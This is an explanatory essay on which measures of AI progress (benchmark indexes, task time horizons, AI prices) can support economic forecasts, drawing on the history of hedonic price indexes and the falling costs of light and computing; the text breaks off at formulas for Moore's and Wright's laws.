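# Measures of AI progress for forecasting economic transformation

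## What an economic forecast needs from a measure of AI progress

Forecasts of how artificial intelligence (AI) will affect the economy usually start from a measure of progress in the technology. Researchers track the computing power used in AI systems, models' scores on standard tests, the length of the tasks models can complete, and the price of completing a given piece of work. A forecaster extends one of these series into the future to infer when employment, productivity or economic growth will change. The choice of series strongly affects the forecast, because in 2026 they suggest very different rates of progress.

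Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI, combines results from many tests into a single score per model, and the best score has risen by a steady 14 points a year since September 2024. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures ability by "time horizon", the length of task, timed on skilled humans, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. Among models released since 2023, that length has doubled about every 131 days. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) estimates that AI services of constant quality became about 40% cheaper a year between January 2025 and July 2026. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) finds that the cost of reaching a given test score falls by a factor of 13 a year, or 92%.

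Some of the disagreement comes from the scales. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) notes that the logarithm of METR's time horizon moved closely with Epoch's index until METR's tasks became too easy for the best models. The same models can therefore produce a straight line on Epoch's index and an exponential curve on METR's time horizon. Not every developer has advanced at a steady rate on the index. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, relays a METR finding that Anthropic has advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as before. The two price estimates differ because Zhu's index covers the whole range of models on sale, while Roodman and Bye track the cheapest way to reach a given score.

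### What counts as economic transformation

Forecasters often mean different things by "transformation". The most demanding definitions set a rate of growth. In a 2021 report for the foundation Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson defined explosive growth as world output rising by at least 30% a year, roughly ten times the recent pace. An economy growing at 30% a year doubles in less than three years, compared with about 23 years at 3%.

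In a 2018 essay on how abruptly AI might arrive, AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano asked whether world output would double over some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year, which would be unprecedented for the world economy but still below Davidson's threshold.

Other definitions are based on the work AI can do. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND, defines artificial general intelligence as systems that can perform most economically valuable work at or above human level. OpenAI's charter has similar wording. Systems could meet this definition with little change in economic output if firms were slow to adopt them. For that reason, the report treats capability, deployment and societal transformation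 separately.

Wording alone can move a forecast by decades. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers that Sarma and colleagues cite, the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047, while the median for full automation of labour was 2116. A year earlier, the median for full automation had been 2164. Such a large shift between surveys makes the medians weak evidence about dates, but they do show that respondents don't share a view of "most work automated" as a single event.

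### Output, prices and productivity

Growth thresholds refer to real output, and real output depends on how statisticians measure prices. The usual measure of a country's output is gross domestic product, the value of the final goods and services it produces in a year. Added up in the money of the day, this gives nominal output, which rises when people buy more and also when the same purchases cost more. To separate the two, statisticians divide by a price index called a deflator, which they set to 100 in a base year:

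real output = nominal output × 100 ÷ deflator

The deflator can account for most of the measured change in real spending on AI, whereas for most goods it is a modest correction. Suppose nominal consumer spending on AI services rises by 20%, from $100 million in one year to $120 million in the next. The table shows how real spending changes under different assumptions about prices.

| Price series used as the deflator | Deflator in year two | Real spending in year two, in year-one dollars |
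|---|---|---|
| No change in price | 100 | $120 million |
| Each model's own posted price (Zhu) | 93 | $129 million |
| Price at constant capability (Zhu) | 60 | $200 million |
| Price of a fixed test score (Roodman and Bye) | 7.7 | $1,560 million |

Consumers buy the same things in every row. The bottom row is the least plausible description of output because, as Zhu explains, a series that follows the cheapest model at a given score measures an efficiency frontier, whereas a deflator has to average over everything people buy, including the expensive models. Still, the middle rows alone give real growth of anywhere from 29% to 100%.

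Productivity is real output divided by the inputs used to produce it. Labour productivity is output per hour worked. Total factor productivity is output per unit of labour and capital combined, where capital means equipment, buildings and software. A country that builds many data centres can raise its labour productivity without using its resources any better, so its total factor productivity may not rise. An error in the deflator affects both measures, because it changes measured real output but not the hours worked.

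### From a trend to an economic claim

To forecast economic transformation from a measure of AI progress, a forecaster extrapolates the measure, chooses a threshold on it, and assumes a link between crossing that threshold and a change in economic output.

The journalist Timothy B. Lee provides a clear example of the first two. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, Lee (2026) reasoned in April that if task length kept doubling every six or seven months, models would complete week-long tasks (40 hours of human labour) in 2027 and month-long tasks (160 hours) in 2028. METR put Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, at about 12 hours, and 160 hours is 3.7 doublings further on. Models would reach 160 hours in February 2028 at the 196-day doubling time that METR finds over its whole record, or in June 2027 at the 131-day doubling time since 2023.

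Other errors in these two steps are of similar size. Choosing a week as the threshold instead of a month brings the date forward by two doublings, or about nine to thirteen months. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked the estimates to allow for uncertainty in the human completion times. Doubling times changed by less than 10%, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3, which would move the date by another five to eight months. METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours, and that uncertainty could move the date by as much as sixteen months.

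Suppose three forecasters accept the same trend and the same threshold, and differ only about the link. (The cost shares are invented for the example.) The first believes that a month-long horizon on software tasks will halve the cost of writing software, which makes up 2% of all costs in the economy, for a one-time saving of 1% of output. The second treats the software horizon as a guide to all work done at a computer, which makes up 40% of costs, and gets a saving of 20%. Spread over ten years, these savings add about 0.1 and 1.8 percentage points to annual growth, so both forecasts are far below 30% a year. The third forecaster predicts explosive growth, because they expect AI to take over AI research at that point, with each generation of models speeding up the next.

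Doubts about the trend and the threshold moved the date by months, or at most by a little over a year. Different assumptions about the link between AI progress and the economy changed the size of the predicted effect twentyfold, and then changed what kind of effect was predicted. The time-horizon data provide no basis for choosing among these forecasters.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that an 8-hour horizon does not mean AI can automate all jobs, since the human times come from people with little prior knowledge of the project, like a new hire. METR's tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and they are tidier than paid work, which tends to involve other people and goals that no program can score. Epoch AI acknowledges a similar gap between its own index and economic value, and hopes index points can eventually be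 converted into developers' revenue.

Policy thresholds can also leave the link between AI progress and economic output unspecified. Sarma and colleagues suggest that planners with long timelines should revise their assumptions once AI can complete multiweek software projects on its own, or once it substantially automates more than half of AI research. These are sensible triggers for rethinking a plan, but neither comes with a figure for output.

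### The candidates and the tests

Measures of AI progress differ in how closely they relate to the economy. Computing power is an input. It measures how much calculation developers can buy, and Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts its growth at 2.6 times in a year. Benchmark scores, alone or combined into an index, measure capability as the share of test questions a model gets right. The time horizon measures capability in hours of human work. The cost of getting work done is a price, which researchers can define narrowly, as the cost of reaching a test score, or broadly, as the cost of one acceptable result, including failed attempts and checking. None of these directly measures outcomes such as revenue, employment and output, which the forecast is meant to predict.

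An economic forecast first needs a measure of AI progress whose unit stays constant, which is hard to maintain when models outgrow the tests. In January 2026, METR enlarged its set of tasks, and the estimated doubling time for models since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. The change in tasks thus raised the estimated annual growth in task length from 4.6-fold to 6.9-fold. The revision does not discredit the trend, because the statistical intervals overlap and the doubling time over the full record hardly changed. But a forecaster who extrapolated the recent trend would have reached different dates before and after the revision.

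Equal steps on the measure should also represent equal amounts of progress, because extrapolation projects the size of steps as well as their direction. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) examined 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty for AI barely rises between tasks of 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A scale can also rank models correctly without reliably measuring how much better one is than another. When Zhu removed six benchmarks that showed signs of contamination (test material leaking into the models' training data) from a capability scale built from benchmark scores, the ranking of models barely changed, with a correlation of 0.998. But under two of Zhu's three statistical treatments, the removal roughly halved the part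 of the price decline attributed to rising capability.

A forecast also needs a measure that covers work people pay for. The five benchmarks behind Roodman and Bye's thirteenfold figure cover mathematics, hard sciences and games of skill such as chess, and Roodman and Bye call benchmarks an imperfect proxy for what AI costs in the market. Zhu's data include two tests designed around economically valued work, but of the 782 models on the scale, only eleven have scores on one test and twelve on the other. METR has begun to widen its coverage in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), the exponential trend continues on some capabilities, but when METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff found none of them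 useful. Much paid work is more like designing an evaluation than like taking a coding test with an automatic grader.

An economic forecast needs a measure of AI progress that includes cost. METR pays its human testers at least $50 an hour, according to Lee. An AI system that does an hour of their work for $5 gets the same score as one that does it for $500, but only the first is commercially viable. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) argues that much benchmark progress has been possible only with more expensive models, so scores alone may give a distorted picture of capability per dollar. An employer would want to know the cost of a finished piece of work, but that is the hardest figure to get. Zhu tried to track it over time and could not establish that the price per completed task, adjusted for quality, had fallen at all. Zhu had only a single measurement, from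 the summer of 2026, of how much text each model generates per task, and had to apply it to every earlier month.

Finally, the measure has to change before the economy does. Employment and output cover paid work and reflect its cost by definition, but by the time they shift, there is little left to forecast. Computing power changes early because developers must secure chips before they can train or run a model, but for the same reason it is a poor guide to what the models will be worth. Every series involves some trade-off between changing early and reflecting economic value.

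A leading indicator must also stay reliable until the economic effect it is meant to predict arrives. By May 2026 METR was warning that its estimates above 16 hours were unreliable because too few of its tasks were hard enough. Three months later Epoch AI reported, based on its polling, that people who use AI at work still mostly use it for only part of a task.

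## How price indexes account for better products

Growth in real AI spending depends heavily on how the deflator accounts for improvements in models. Economists faced the same problem decades ago with cars and computers, and the standard methods and objections still come from work on those two products.

A price index has to hold quality constant because real output is meant to be a quantity. Landefeld and Grimm (2000), in *A Note on the Impact of Hedonics and Computers on Real GDP*, compare computers to strawberries. Statisticians track the price of strawberries by weight rather than by the box, since a grower can change what goes into the box. Suppose a factory ships as many computers as last year, at the same price, and each one is twice as good. Its real output doubles if the deflator falls by half to reflect the improvement, but doesn't grow if the deflator ignores it.

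The error in measured growth for the whole economy depends on how much people spend on the product. If a deflator falls 10 percentage points a year too slowly, and the product makes up 1% of gross domestic product (GDP), measured GDP growth is about 0.1 percentage points too low.

### Matched models

The traditional method holds quality constant by comparing each product only with itself. Statisticians record the price of a particular model this month and next month, take the ratio, and average the ratios over all the models on sale in both months. They then multiply the monthly averages together to get a matched-model index.

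A new model enters the index only in its second month, when it has an earlier price of its own for comparison. The calculation excludes any gap between the new model's price and that of the model it replaces, which in effect treats the whole gap as a difference in quality. A statistician who replaces a $4 model with a $2 one is therefore assuming that the second is half as good.

That assumption causes little error if sellers cut the prices of old models when better ones arrive. Landefeld and Grimm cite a study of personal computers by Aizcorbe, Corrado and Doms, in which the prices of Pentium I computers fell as Pentium II computers arrived. For desktop computers between 1994 and 1998, a matched-model index fell by 30.6% a year and a quality-adjusted index fell by 31.0%.

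Pakes (2003), in *A Reconsideration of Hedonic Price Indexes with an Application to PC's*, got a very different result for almost the same years. The matched-model index hardly moved, while quality-adjusted prices fell by 15–19% a year. Pakes compared prices a year apart, and about 85% of the computers on sale in one year were no longer sold the next. Models tend to disappear because something better has reduced their value, so the remaining models are those whose prices held up best. Aizcorbe, Corrado and Doms had quarterly data, which probably let them record many of the price cuts before the models disappeared.

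### The hedonic regression

A hedonic index uses price differences between models on sale at the same time to estimate what the market charges for quality. In its simplest form, the regression is

log price = a + b × quality + month effect

Each observation is one model in one month. The constant a sets the general level of prices in the base month. The coefficient b is the premium for one more unit of quality, which is a percentage because the price is in logarithms. The month effect is the difference in log price from the base month for models of the same quality, so it is zero in the base month. The index is the exponential of the month effect, multiplied by 100. In practice, the equation also has an error term, and researchers often replace the single quality score with several characteristics, such as speed and memory.

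A small example shows how much the two methods' results can differ. Two models are on sale in January. Two better ones go on sale in February at the same prices, and the old ones leave the market at the end of that month.

| Model | Quality | January | February | March |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old basic | 1 | $2 | $2 | – |
| Old premium | 2 | $4 | $4 | – |
| New basic | 2 | – | $2 | $2 |
| New premium | 3 | – | $4 | $4 |

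No model's price ever changes, so the matched-model index stays at 100. But anyone who wanted quality 2 had to pay $4 in January and only $2 from February onward.

The hedonic index uses each model's price in the month it first appears in the table. Within each pair, one more unit of quality doubles the price, so b is the natural logarithm of 2, or about 0.69. January's prices fit the equation with a = 0. The new basic model has quality 2 and would have cost $4 in January, but it costs $2. The month effect for February is therefore −0.69, and the index falls from 100 to 50.

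If sellers ship one of each current model, they take in $6 in both January and March. March's output is worth $6 in January dollars when deflated by the matched-model index, but $12 when deflated by the hedonic index. The $12 is what March's models, of quality 2 and 3, would have cost at January's rates ($4 and $8).

The result depends on leaving out the old models' February prices. A regression on all eight prices in the table gives a fall of only 37% between January and March, because the old premium model at $4 counts as much as the new basic model of the same quality at $2. Few people would buy the old one, but posted prices don't show how much each model sells. A statistician with sales figures could give the old models less weight.

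Statisticians can also use a hedonic regression to adjust a single price in an otherwise matched index. Wasshausen and Moulton's *The Role of Hedonic Methods in Measuring Real GDP* gives the example of a $1,000 laptop whose replacement costs $1,200 and has a processor 100 megahertz faster. If the regression values each megahertz at $3.50, the extra speed is worth $350. Subtracting this from $1,200 gives a quality-adjusted price of $850, so the index falls by 15% although the sticker price rose by 20%.

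### Cars, computers and microprocessors

The hedonic method began with cars. Andrew Court coined the term "hedonic" in the 1930s, reasoning that power, speed and interior room made a car satisfying to own. *Hedonic Price Indexes for Automobiles* (Griliches, 1961) brought the idea to the attention of government statisticians, though Griliches claimed no originality for the paper in a later retrospective.

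Griliches collected list prices and specifications for American four-door sedans. Between 1954 and 1960, the average list price in the sample rose by 18.7%, and the official wholesale index for cars rose by 19.7%. Meanwhile, average horsepower rose from 141 to 211, and cars grew heavier and longer. With horsepower, weight, length and a few features such as power steering held constant, prices rose by only 2.3%, too little to distinguish from no change.

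The Bureau of Economic Analysis, which compiles the US national accounts, introduced a hedonic price index for computers in December 1985. Until then it had no acceptable price index for computers and held their price at 100 in every year. It worked with IBM on the new index and later extended it back to 1959. According to Wasshausen and Moulton, the quality-adjusted price of computers and related equipment fell by an average of 16.9% a year between 1959 and 2005, which compounds to a factor of about 5,000.

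When US growth picked up in the late 1990s, some commentators suspected that the new deflators were responsible. Landefeld and Grimm estimated an upper limit for the effect. The average price of a personal computer, unadjusted for quality, fell by 7.7% a year between 1995 and 1999, while the hedonic index fell by 33.3% a year. Weighted by the share of computers in GDP, the difference added at most a quarter of a percentage point to annual growth, which had risen by 1.4 points compared with 1973–95. Wasshausen and Moulton repeated the exercise for 2001–05 and found an effect of less than 0.1 points. Quality adjustment can also raise measured inflation, as it did slightly for video recorders and rent when it was introduced.

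The best-documented failure of a matched-model index involves microprocessors. Byrne, Oliner and Sichel (2017), in *How Fast Are Semiconductor Prices Falling?*, examined Intel's price lists for desktop chips. Every chip introduced in 2000 and 2001 had a price cut within a year, compared with about 60% of those introduced between 2004 and 2009 and about 20% of those introduced between 2010 and 2012. As Intel cut posted prices less often, the official producer price index, which used matched models, almost stopped falling. Byrne and colleagues built one hedonic index on scores from SPEC, a standard set of performance tests, and another on technical specifications such as clock speed (the number of basic processing steps per second) and the number of processor cores. The table gives average annual price changes.

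| Period | Official matched-model index | Hedonic index, SPEC performance | Hedonic index, specifications |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000–04 | −48% | −42% | −41% |
| 2004–09 | −26% | −46% | −18% |
| 2009–13 | −6% | −42% | −14% |

Over the last four years, the price of a $100 chip would have fallen to $78 at the official rate and to $11 at the performance-based rate. The posted prices of newly introduced chips are also evidence against the official figure. With no quality adjustment, they fell by 11% a year between 2000 and 2013, and the decline did not slow towards the end. Since each year's chips were better than the previous year's, the price at constant quality must have fallen faster than that.

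Nobody outside Intel knows why the posted prices became sticky. Intel may have kept the prices of old chips high and let their sales dwindle, or it may have given large buyers discounts that never appeared on the list. Either way, the posted price of an old chip is a poor guide to what people were paying for computing power. Byrne and colleagues therefore used only prices from each chip's first year on sale. When they included every posted price, the estimated fall for 2009–13 shrank from 42% a year to 27%, for the same reason that it shrank from 50% to 37% in the small example. Zhu found similar stickiness in the posted prices of AI models.

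### Whether a hedonic price measures value

Rosen (1974), in *Hedonic Prices and Implicit Markets*, showed that b is generally not enough to determine what quality is worth to buyers. Buyers choose the model at which a little more quality is worth exactly what it costs, and producers choose what to make by comparing the same price with their own costs. The price schedule that balances their choices depends on the whole range of tastes and costs in the market. In the small example, people who bought the premium model valued the extra unit of quality at $2 or more, and people who bought the basic one valued it at less, so the $2 difference does not measure what either group would have been willing to pay.

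Rosen assumed perfect competition, while Pakes allowed for market power. In Pakes's model, a hedonic price is the cost of producing one more unit plus a mark-up, both averaged over products with the same characteristics. A firm with the only fast computer can charge a large mark-up for speed. Once a rival brings out a faster one, the mark-up shrinks and the coefficient on speed, b, changes, even if speed is as useful as before. In Pakes's regressions, the coefficient on processor speed changed sign between years.

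A hedonic index estimates what a given set of characteristics would have cost in another period if it had been on sale, which Griliches called a "relatively modest question". It does not assess whether buyers are right to pay that price, a question one can raise about any good. Output statistics value everything else at market prices, so a deflator that does the same is at least consistent with them.

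Pakes showed that the index can also be informative about welfare, even though b has no clear meaning on its own. For example, someone who bought quality 2 for $4 in January can buy it for $2 in February, so they could lose $2 of income and still live exactly as before. They might do even better by switching to quality 3. The measured price fall is therefore a lower limit on the benefit to existing buyers, provided that the old quality, or something close to it, remains on sale. Although the coefficients were unstable, the index hardly changed when Pakes tried several specifications.

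Changes in b matter more over long intervals. The consumer price index for new cars, which covered only Chevrolets, Fords and Plymouths, rose by 11.3% between 1954 and 1960. When Griliches adjusted the index for quality using the rates buyers paid for horsepower, weight and length in 1950, it fell by 26.6%. At 1960 rates it fell by only 1.0%, because horsepower and length had become much cheaper. The usual remedy is to re-estimate b often. Byrne and colleagues ran a separate regression for each pair of neighbouring years and linked the results.

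A related objection is that buyers may not value the improvement. The economics blog Conversable Economist makes this point about AI, arguing that extra speed and power may be worth little beyond some level. This is a strong objection to estimates of AI output that multiply the gains in chips by the gains in algorithms, because those estimates ignore what users would pay for the gains. It is a weaker objection to a regression. If customers won't pay more for a faster model, fast and slow models sell for similar prices, so b is close to zero and further gains in speed barely affect the index.

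List prices could still reflect a manufacturer's mistaken idea of what customers want. Griliches checked this against the second-hand market, where manufacturers don't set the prices. Regressions on cars about a year old gave roughly the same premiums for horsepower and weight as regressions on new ones.

### Choosing the characteristic

The two hedonic indexes for microprocessors use the same price lists, yet between 2009 and 2013 one fell three times as fast as the other. The difference comes from clock speed. Until about 2004, Intel made chips faster mainly by raising clock speed, and either index would have worked. Then overheating ended the increases, and Intel turned to multiple cores and better designs. Scores on the SPEC tests kept rising by 29% a year. The regression on specifications included the number of cores, but its implied measure of chip quality still followed clock speed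 and was flat after 2010.

Byrne and colleagues argue for the performance scores because these measure what a user gets out of the chip on tasks such as word processing and speech recognition. The other index could be right only if chips barely improved for a decade or customers placed almost no value on the improvement, and neither is plausible. But the two indexes agreed before 2004, and no one could have predicted from that agreement how far they would diverge afterwards.

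Griliches anticipated this kind of failure. Weight helped explain car prices in the regressions because it was a proxy for size, not because buyers wanted heavy cars. If every manufacturer switched to an aluminium alloy that halved the weight of its cars, a statistician who didn't know about the change would conclude that quality had fallen sharply. Griliches thought such changes would usually be gradual and well publicised, so statisticians could correct for them. The same regressions put a premium of about 22% on cars with power steering as standard equipment. Power steering and power brakes together cost only about $130, but the premium was larger because standard power steering was a proxy for being a luxury car.

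### Goods with no earlier price

A regression can price a new combination of familiar characteristics, such as a car with more horsepower than any earlier one, but not a characteristic that no earlier product had. When the first portable computers appeared, for example, there was no earlier premium for portability to estimate. Griliches advised adjusting for the characteristics one can measure and accepting that "half a loaf may be better than none".

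Pakes notes that neither matched-model nor hedonic indexes capture the gain to people who would have paid far more for a laptop than it cost, or the benefit of having more varieties to choose from. To measure these gains, an economist needs a model of what households want, which can be used to estimate how much people would have paid for a product before it existed. Such a model requires many more assumptions than a hedonic regression, and Pakes did not consider this approach practical for official indexes. Hedonic methods therefore work best for improved versions of existing products and leave out much of the benefit when a product does something new.

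### Spacing as well as ranking

The regression implies a simple formula for how the index moves between two months:

change in month effect = change in average log price − b × change in average quality

In the small example, the average log price doesn't change and average quality rises by one unit, so the index falls entirely because of the last term. Any error in the measured quality gain directly causes an error in the calculated price change.

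Two tests can rank models in the same order and still imply different falls in price. Suppose both score the old models at 1 and 2, but the first scores the new models at 2.1 and 3.1 and the second scores them at 3 and 4. The ranking is the same, and b is 0.69 on both tests, but the hedonic index falls by 53% on the first and 75% on the second.

The choice of unit, by contrast, makes no difference. If every test score were multiplied by ten, b would shrink to a tenth and the index would stay the same. The index depends on the gap between generations of models relative to the gaps between models on sale together, because the market puts a price only on the latter. A quality measure for a price index must therefore keep the same scale as products improve and new tests replace old ones. The spacing between AI models on Zhu's capability scale, unlike their ranking, depended on whether the scale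 included six suspect benchmarks.

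## What the price histories of light and computing show

Physicists measure light in lumens, a unit that doesn't depend on the source. This gives artificial light a quality measure that keeps its scale as products change, which is hard to find for cars or computers. A candle gives off about 13 lumens, and a typical modern bulb nearly a hundred times as many. A lumen-hour is one lumen for one hour, whether it comes from burning whale oil or a hot wire.

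The economist William Nordhaus used this unit to test ordinary price indexes. In *Do Real-Output and Real-Wage Measures Capture Reality?* (1996), he estimated the price of light back to Babylonian times and compared it with the price a conventional index would have recorded since 1800.

### From candles to lumen-hours

The price of a lumen-hour depends on the price of fuel and on how much light a device gets from it. Nordhaus measured the efficiency of ancient devices himself. According to the BBC's *Why the falling cost of light matters*, he burned 20 pounds of firewood and recorded the glow with a light meter, then repeated the test with sesame oil in a Roman lamp. The wood lasted three hours, while an eggcupful of oil burned all day and more brightly.

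HumanProgress' *Lighting Costs Near Nothing Now* gives efficiencies for later devices. A candle made of spermaceti, a wax from sperm whales, produced about 0.1 lumens per watt, and an early gas lamp produced 0.25. Filament bulbs produced 2.6 in 1883 and 14 in 1990, and a compact fluorescent bulb produced 68 in 1992.

A conventional index follows the prices of the things people buy to make light. Like any matched-model index, it misses most of the gains in lighting, which came when households switched from one product to another. The Economist's *The trouble with GDP* (2016) reports that the price of light measured this way rose by a factor of three to five between 1800 and 1992. *Introduction to "The Economics of New Goods"* (Bresnahan and Gordon, 1996) reports that the price of a lumen-hour fell to one three-hundredth of its 1800 level. Multiplying the two changes gives roughly the range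 that Nordhaus reports, in which conventional indexes overstate the growth in the price of light by a factor of 900 to 1,600. This is equivalent to a gap of about 3.6% a year, compounded over 192 years.

Light fell even further in terms of the work needed to pay for it, because money wages rose about 150-fold over the same period.

| Date | Source of light | Work needed for 1,000 lumen-hours |
|---|---|---|
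| Paleolithic | Wood fire | 58 hours |
| 1800 | Candle | 5.4 hours |
| 1900 | Filament bulb | 13 minutes |
| 1990 | Filament bulb | 2 seconds |
| 1992 | Compact fluorescent bulb | 0.4 seconds |

The last two rows show a weakness in the series. The fivefold fall in price over two years reflects a switch to a more efficient kind of bulb, not an equal fall in the cost of producing light. If the series had stayed with the filament bulb, the money price would have fallen to about one sixtieth of its 1800 level, and the gap from a conventional index would be about 2.8% a year. The same difference between a frontier and an average separates Roodman and Bye's AI prices from Zhu's. A separate British series by Fouquet and Pearson, which Our World in Data's *Light at Night* describes, includes the cost of equipment and weights each source of light by its share of use. It also shows a fall of more than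 99.9% after inflation, so the collapse in price doesn't depend on following the best bulb.

Nordhaus then made a much bolder estimate for the whole economy, sorting goods into three groups by how much technology had changed them and assuming a rate of error for each. Official data show real wages rising 13-fold between 1800 and 1992, while Nordhaus's adjusted figures were 40-fold and 190-fold. Disposable income per person in the United States was about $17,200 in 1991. The economist Charles Hulten calculated that Nordhaus's figures imply an income in 1800 of $430 or $90 in 1991 dollars, compared with $1,300 on the official figures. Bresnahan and Gordon say these estimates are hard to believe. Unlike the finding on light, which rests on measurements, the wage estimates rest mostly on assumptions about other goods.

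### What a lumen-hour of AI would be

Nordhaus priced the service people want, a lit room, and treated the candle as a means of getting it. AI developers usually charge by the token, a short piece of text that a model reads or writes. A price per token resembles a price per pound of candle wax, since two models may need very different numbers of tokens for the same job. Computing power is also an input, like fuel. The price of reaching a fixed test score is closer to the price of a service, but few people want test questions answered for their own sake.

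For AI, the closest equivalent to a quantity of light is probably a finished piece of work of a specified type and quality, such as a software fault repaired or a customer's complaint resolved. Finished work is harder to add up than light, because several dim lamps can light a room but several poor legal briefs can't replace a good one. AI also does many kinds of work, so a price index would need a basket of tasks, weighted by how much people spend on each.

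Nordhaus (2007), in *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, describes an ideal measure of progress in computing. It would track the prices of a changing mix of tasks, holding the quality of each task constant. A task that no machine could yet do would enter at a price just high enough that nobody would buy it. Nordhaus concluded that existing data were far too sparse for this, because there was almost no information on what people used computers for or what each use was worth.

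### Two centuries of computing

Nordhaus measured how fast machines perform standard calculations compared with a person working by hand. Someone who can add two five-digit numbers in seven seconds, and multiply two in 80 seconds, has a computing power of one. The study covers 253 devices and rates early machines mainly on addition, later ones on formulas that combine speed and memory, and modern ones on test suites such as SPEC. Costs include the machine, spread over its life, and estimated running expenses.

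Progress in computing was slow until the 1940s. In a manufacturer's test from 1909, a clerk was six times as fast with an adding machine as by hand, and the calculators of the 1920s and 1930s were perhaps ten times as capable as a skilled clerk. As late as 1946, a Japanese abacus champion beat the US Army's best operator of an electric calculator in four of five contests. Nordhaus estimates that computing productivity grew around 3% a year before the 1940s, probably close to the average for the whole economy.

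The trend broke in about 1944, and the inflation-adjusted cost of a calculation has since fallen by an average of 36% a year, halving about every eighteen months. (Nordhaus reports logarithmic rates, which are larger.) The decline slowed to 19% a year between 1975 and 1985, then sped up to 52% a year over the next decade. From 1850 to 2006, computing improved by a factor of between 2 trillion and 73 trillion, depending on the measure. The highest figure is for the cost of computation relative to wages.

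Nordhaus warns that the data before 1945 are crude, with some estimates for the same machine differing by a factor of three. The tasks also changed. The SPEC suite of 2000 included a particle physics problem that no early calculator could have attempted, and the suite didn't weight tasks by economic importance. To check whether linking so many tests had distorted the index, Nordhaus had a modern computer do a trillion additions and 100 billion multiplications. It was 470 billion times as fast as a person, close to the index's figure of 410 billion. The index is therefore reliable for arithmetic, but this test doesn't establish how well it measures everything else a computer does.

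Over shorter periods, the choice of test made a large difference. Nordhaus compared two sets of scores for the same 30 personal computers, collected over eleven months. The two sets had a correlation of 0.96, but performance per dollar rose by 46% a year on one test and 27% on the other.

Calculation is also only part of what people buy. In late 2005, a processor that sold for $218 went into a computer that sold for $809, and the rest of the price covered things like storage, software and assembly. This helps explain why, relative to general prices, Nordhaus's price of computation fell by about 40% a year from 1969 to 2005, while the official price index for computers and related equipment fell by 17% a year.

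### Why growth did not match

Light and computing became cheaper far faster than the economy grew. Between 1800 and 1992, the work needed to buy a given amount of light fell by a factor of 45,000, while officially measured real wages grew by 1.3% a year. *Accounting for Growth in the Information Age* reports that the number of transistors on a leading chip rose by 34% a year from 1971 to 2000, about a hundred times the rate of US productivity growth.

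Part of the reason is that people spent little on either good. A typical middle-class urban household spent about 4% of its income on lighting in 1800 and less than 1% in the 1990s, according to econlife's *The Light Side of Economic Growth* (2018). If a household in 1800 had wanted no more light than it already had, a 99% fall in price would have saved it 3.96% of its income. A second 99% fall would have saved it only about another 0.04%, even though the price fell by the same proportion.

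Cheaper light can save households a smaller share of their income today than it once could. Nautilus' *Drowning in Light* describes Haitz's law, a forecast made in 2000 that the cost of light from LEDs would fall tenfold every decade. Even if that trend never ended, a household that spends less than 1% of its income on light would save less than 1% of its income on the light it now uses.

People used far more light as it became cheaper. Jeff Tsao and colleagues at Sandia, quoted in Equitable Growth's *Understanding Economic Growth* (2014), found that demand grew enough to offset nearly all the energy that more efficient lighting would have saved, so demand was far from saturated. But the first lamp in a dark house lets someone read or work in the evening, while the twentieth may light an empty corridor. Bresnahan and Gordon point out that earlier generations would have considered most modern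 uses of light wasteful. The total benefit is still large, because the valuable early uses also became cheap, but each further fall in price adds less.

Computing's share of the economy, by contrast, rose as its price fell. Computers, software and office equipment made up 0.1% of the US capital stock in 1945 and 2.3% in 2000. Nordhaus reasons that better computers contribute to economic welfare roughly in proportion to that share, a rule that reappears in later formal models of automation. The same rate of improvement would therefore have contributed about 23 times as much in 2000 as in 1945. Nordhaus also suspects that the value of an extra calculation fell about as fast as its cost.

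### The light bulb and the dynamo

A good's share of spending shows roughly how much its existing buyers save when it gets cheaper, but some inventions also lead to others. The light bulb made evenings more useful, which was a large gain, but a household gets most of that gain once its rooms are well lit. The dynamo, which turns motion into electric current, powered motors, washing machines, radios and many other products that inventors were still developing decades later. Economists call inventions like the dynamo general-purpose technologies.

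The distinction isn't absolute. Bresnahan and Gordon note that the light bulb prompted many inventions in generating and distributing electricity. They also stress that follow-on products take time, and that people must learn to use them. The fundamental patent for air conditioning, for example, dates from 1906, and the technology reached cinemas in 1922, but room units didn't sell to a mass market until the early 1950s.

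How fast a technology's price falls is a poor guide to which kind of invention it will be. In the half-century after its introduction, electricity became about 6% cheaper a year relative to wages. Computing power became about 37% cheaper a year in the six decades after the Second World War. Yet Bresnahan and Gordon place the fastest US productivity growth between about 1920 and 1965, when electric machines and appliances were spreading along with cars, aircraft and antibiotics. In 1996, they found little evidence that personal computers had raised productivity. A forecaster who expects AI to speed up AI research is treating AI as a dynamo. A fast fall in the price of AI would fit either kind of invention, so the forecaster needs evidence about the research.

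### How well the trends extrapolate

Forecasts of prices alone have a better-documented record. The best-known trend is Moore's law, named after Intel co-founder Gordon Moore, who observed in 1965 that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year. *Moore's Law revisited through Intel chip density* notes that the pace later slowed to a doubling every two years. Over a decade, the slower pace produces a 32-fold increase instead of a 1,024-fold one.

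Researchers now use the name for any technology whose cost falls exponentially with time. An older rule, which Theodore Wright proposed for aircraft in 1936, relates cost to the total number of units ever produced:

Moore's law: cost = A × e^(−rt)

Wright's law: cost = B × (cumulative production)^(−w)

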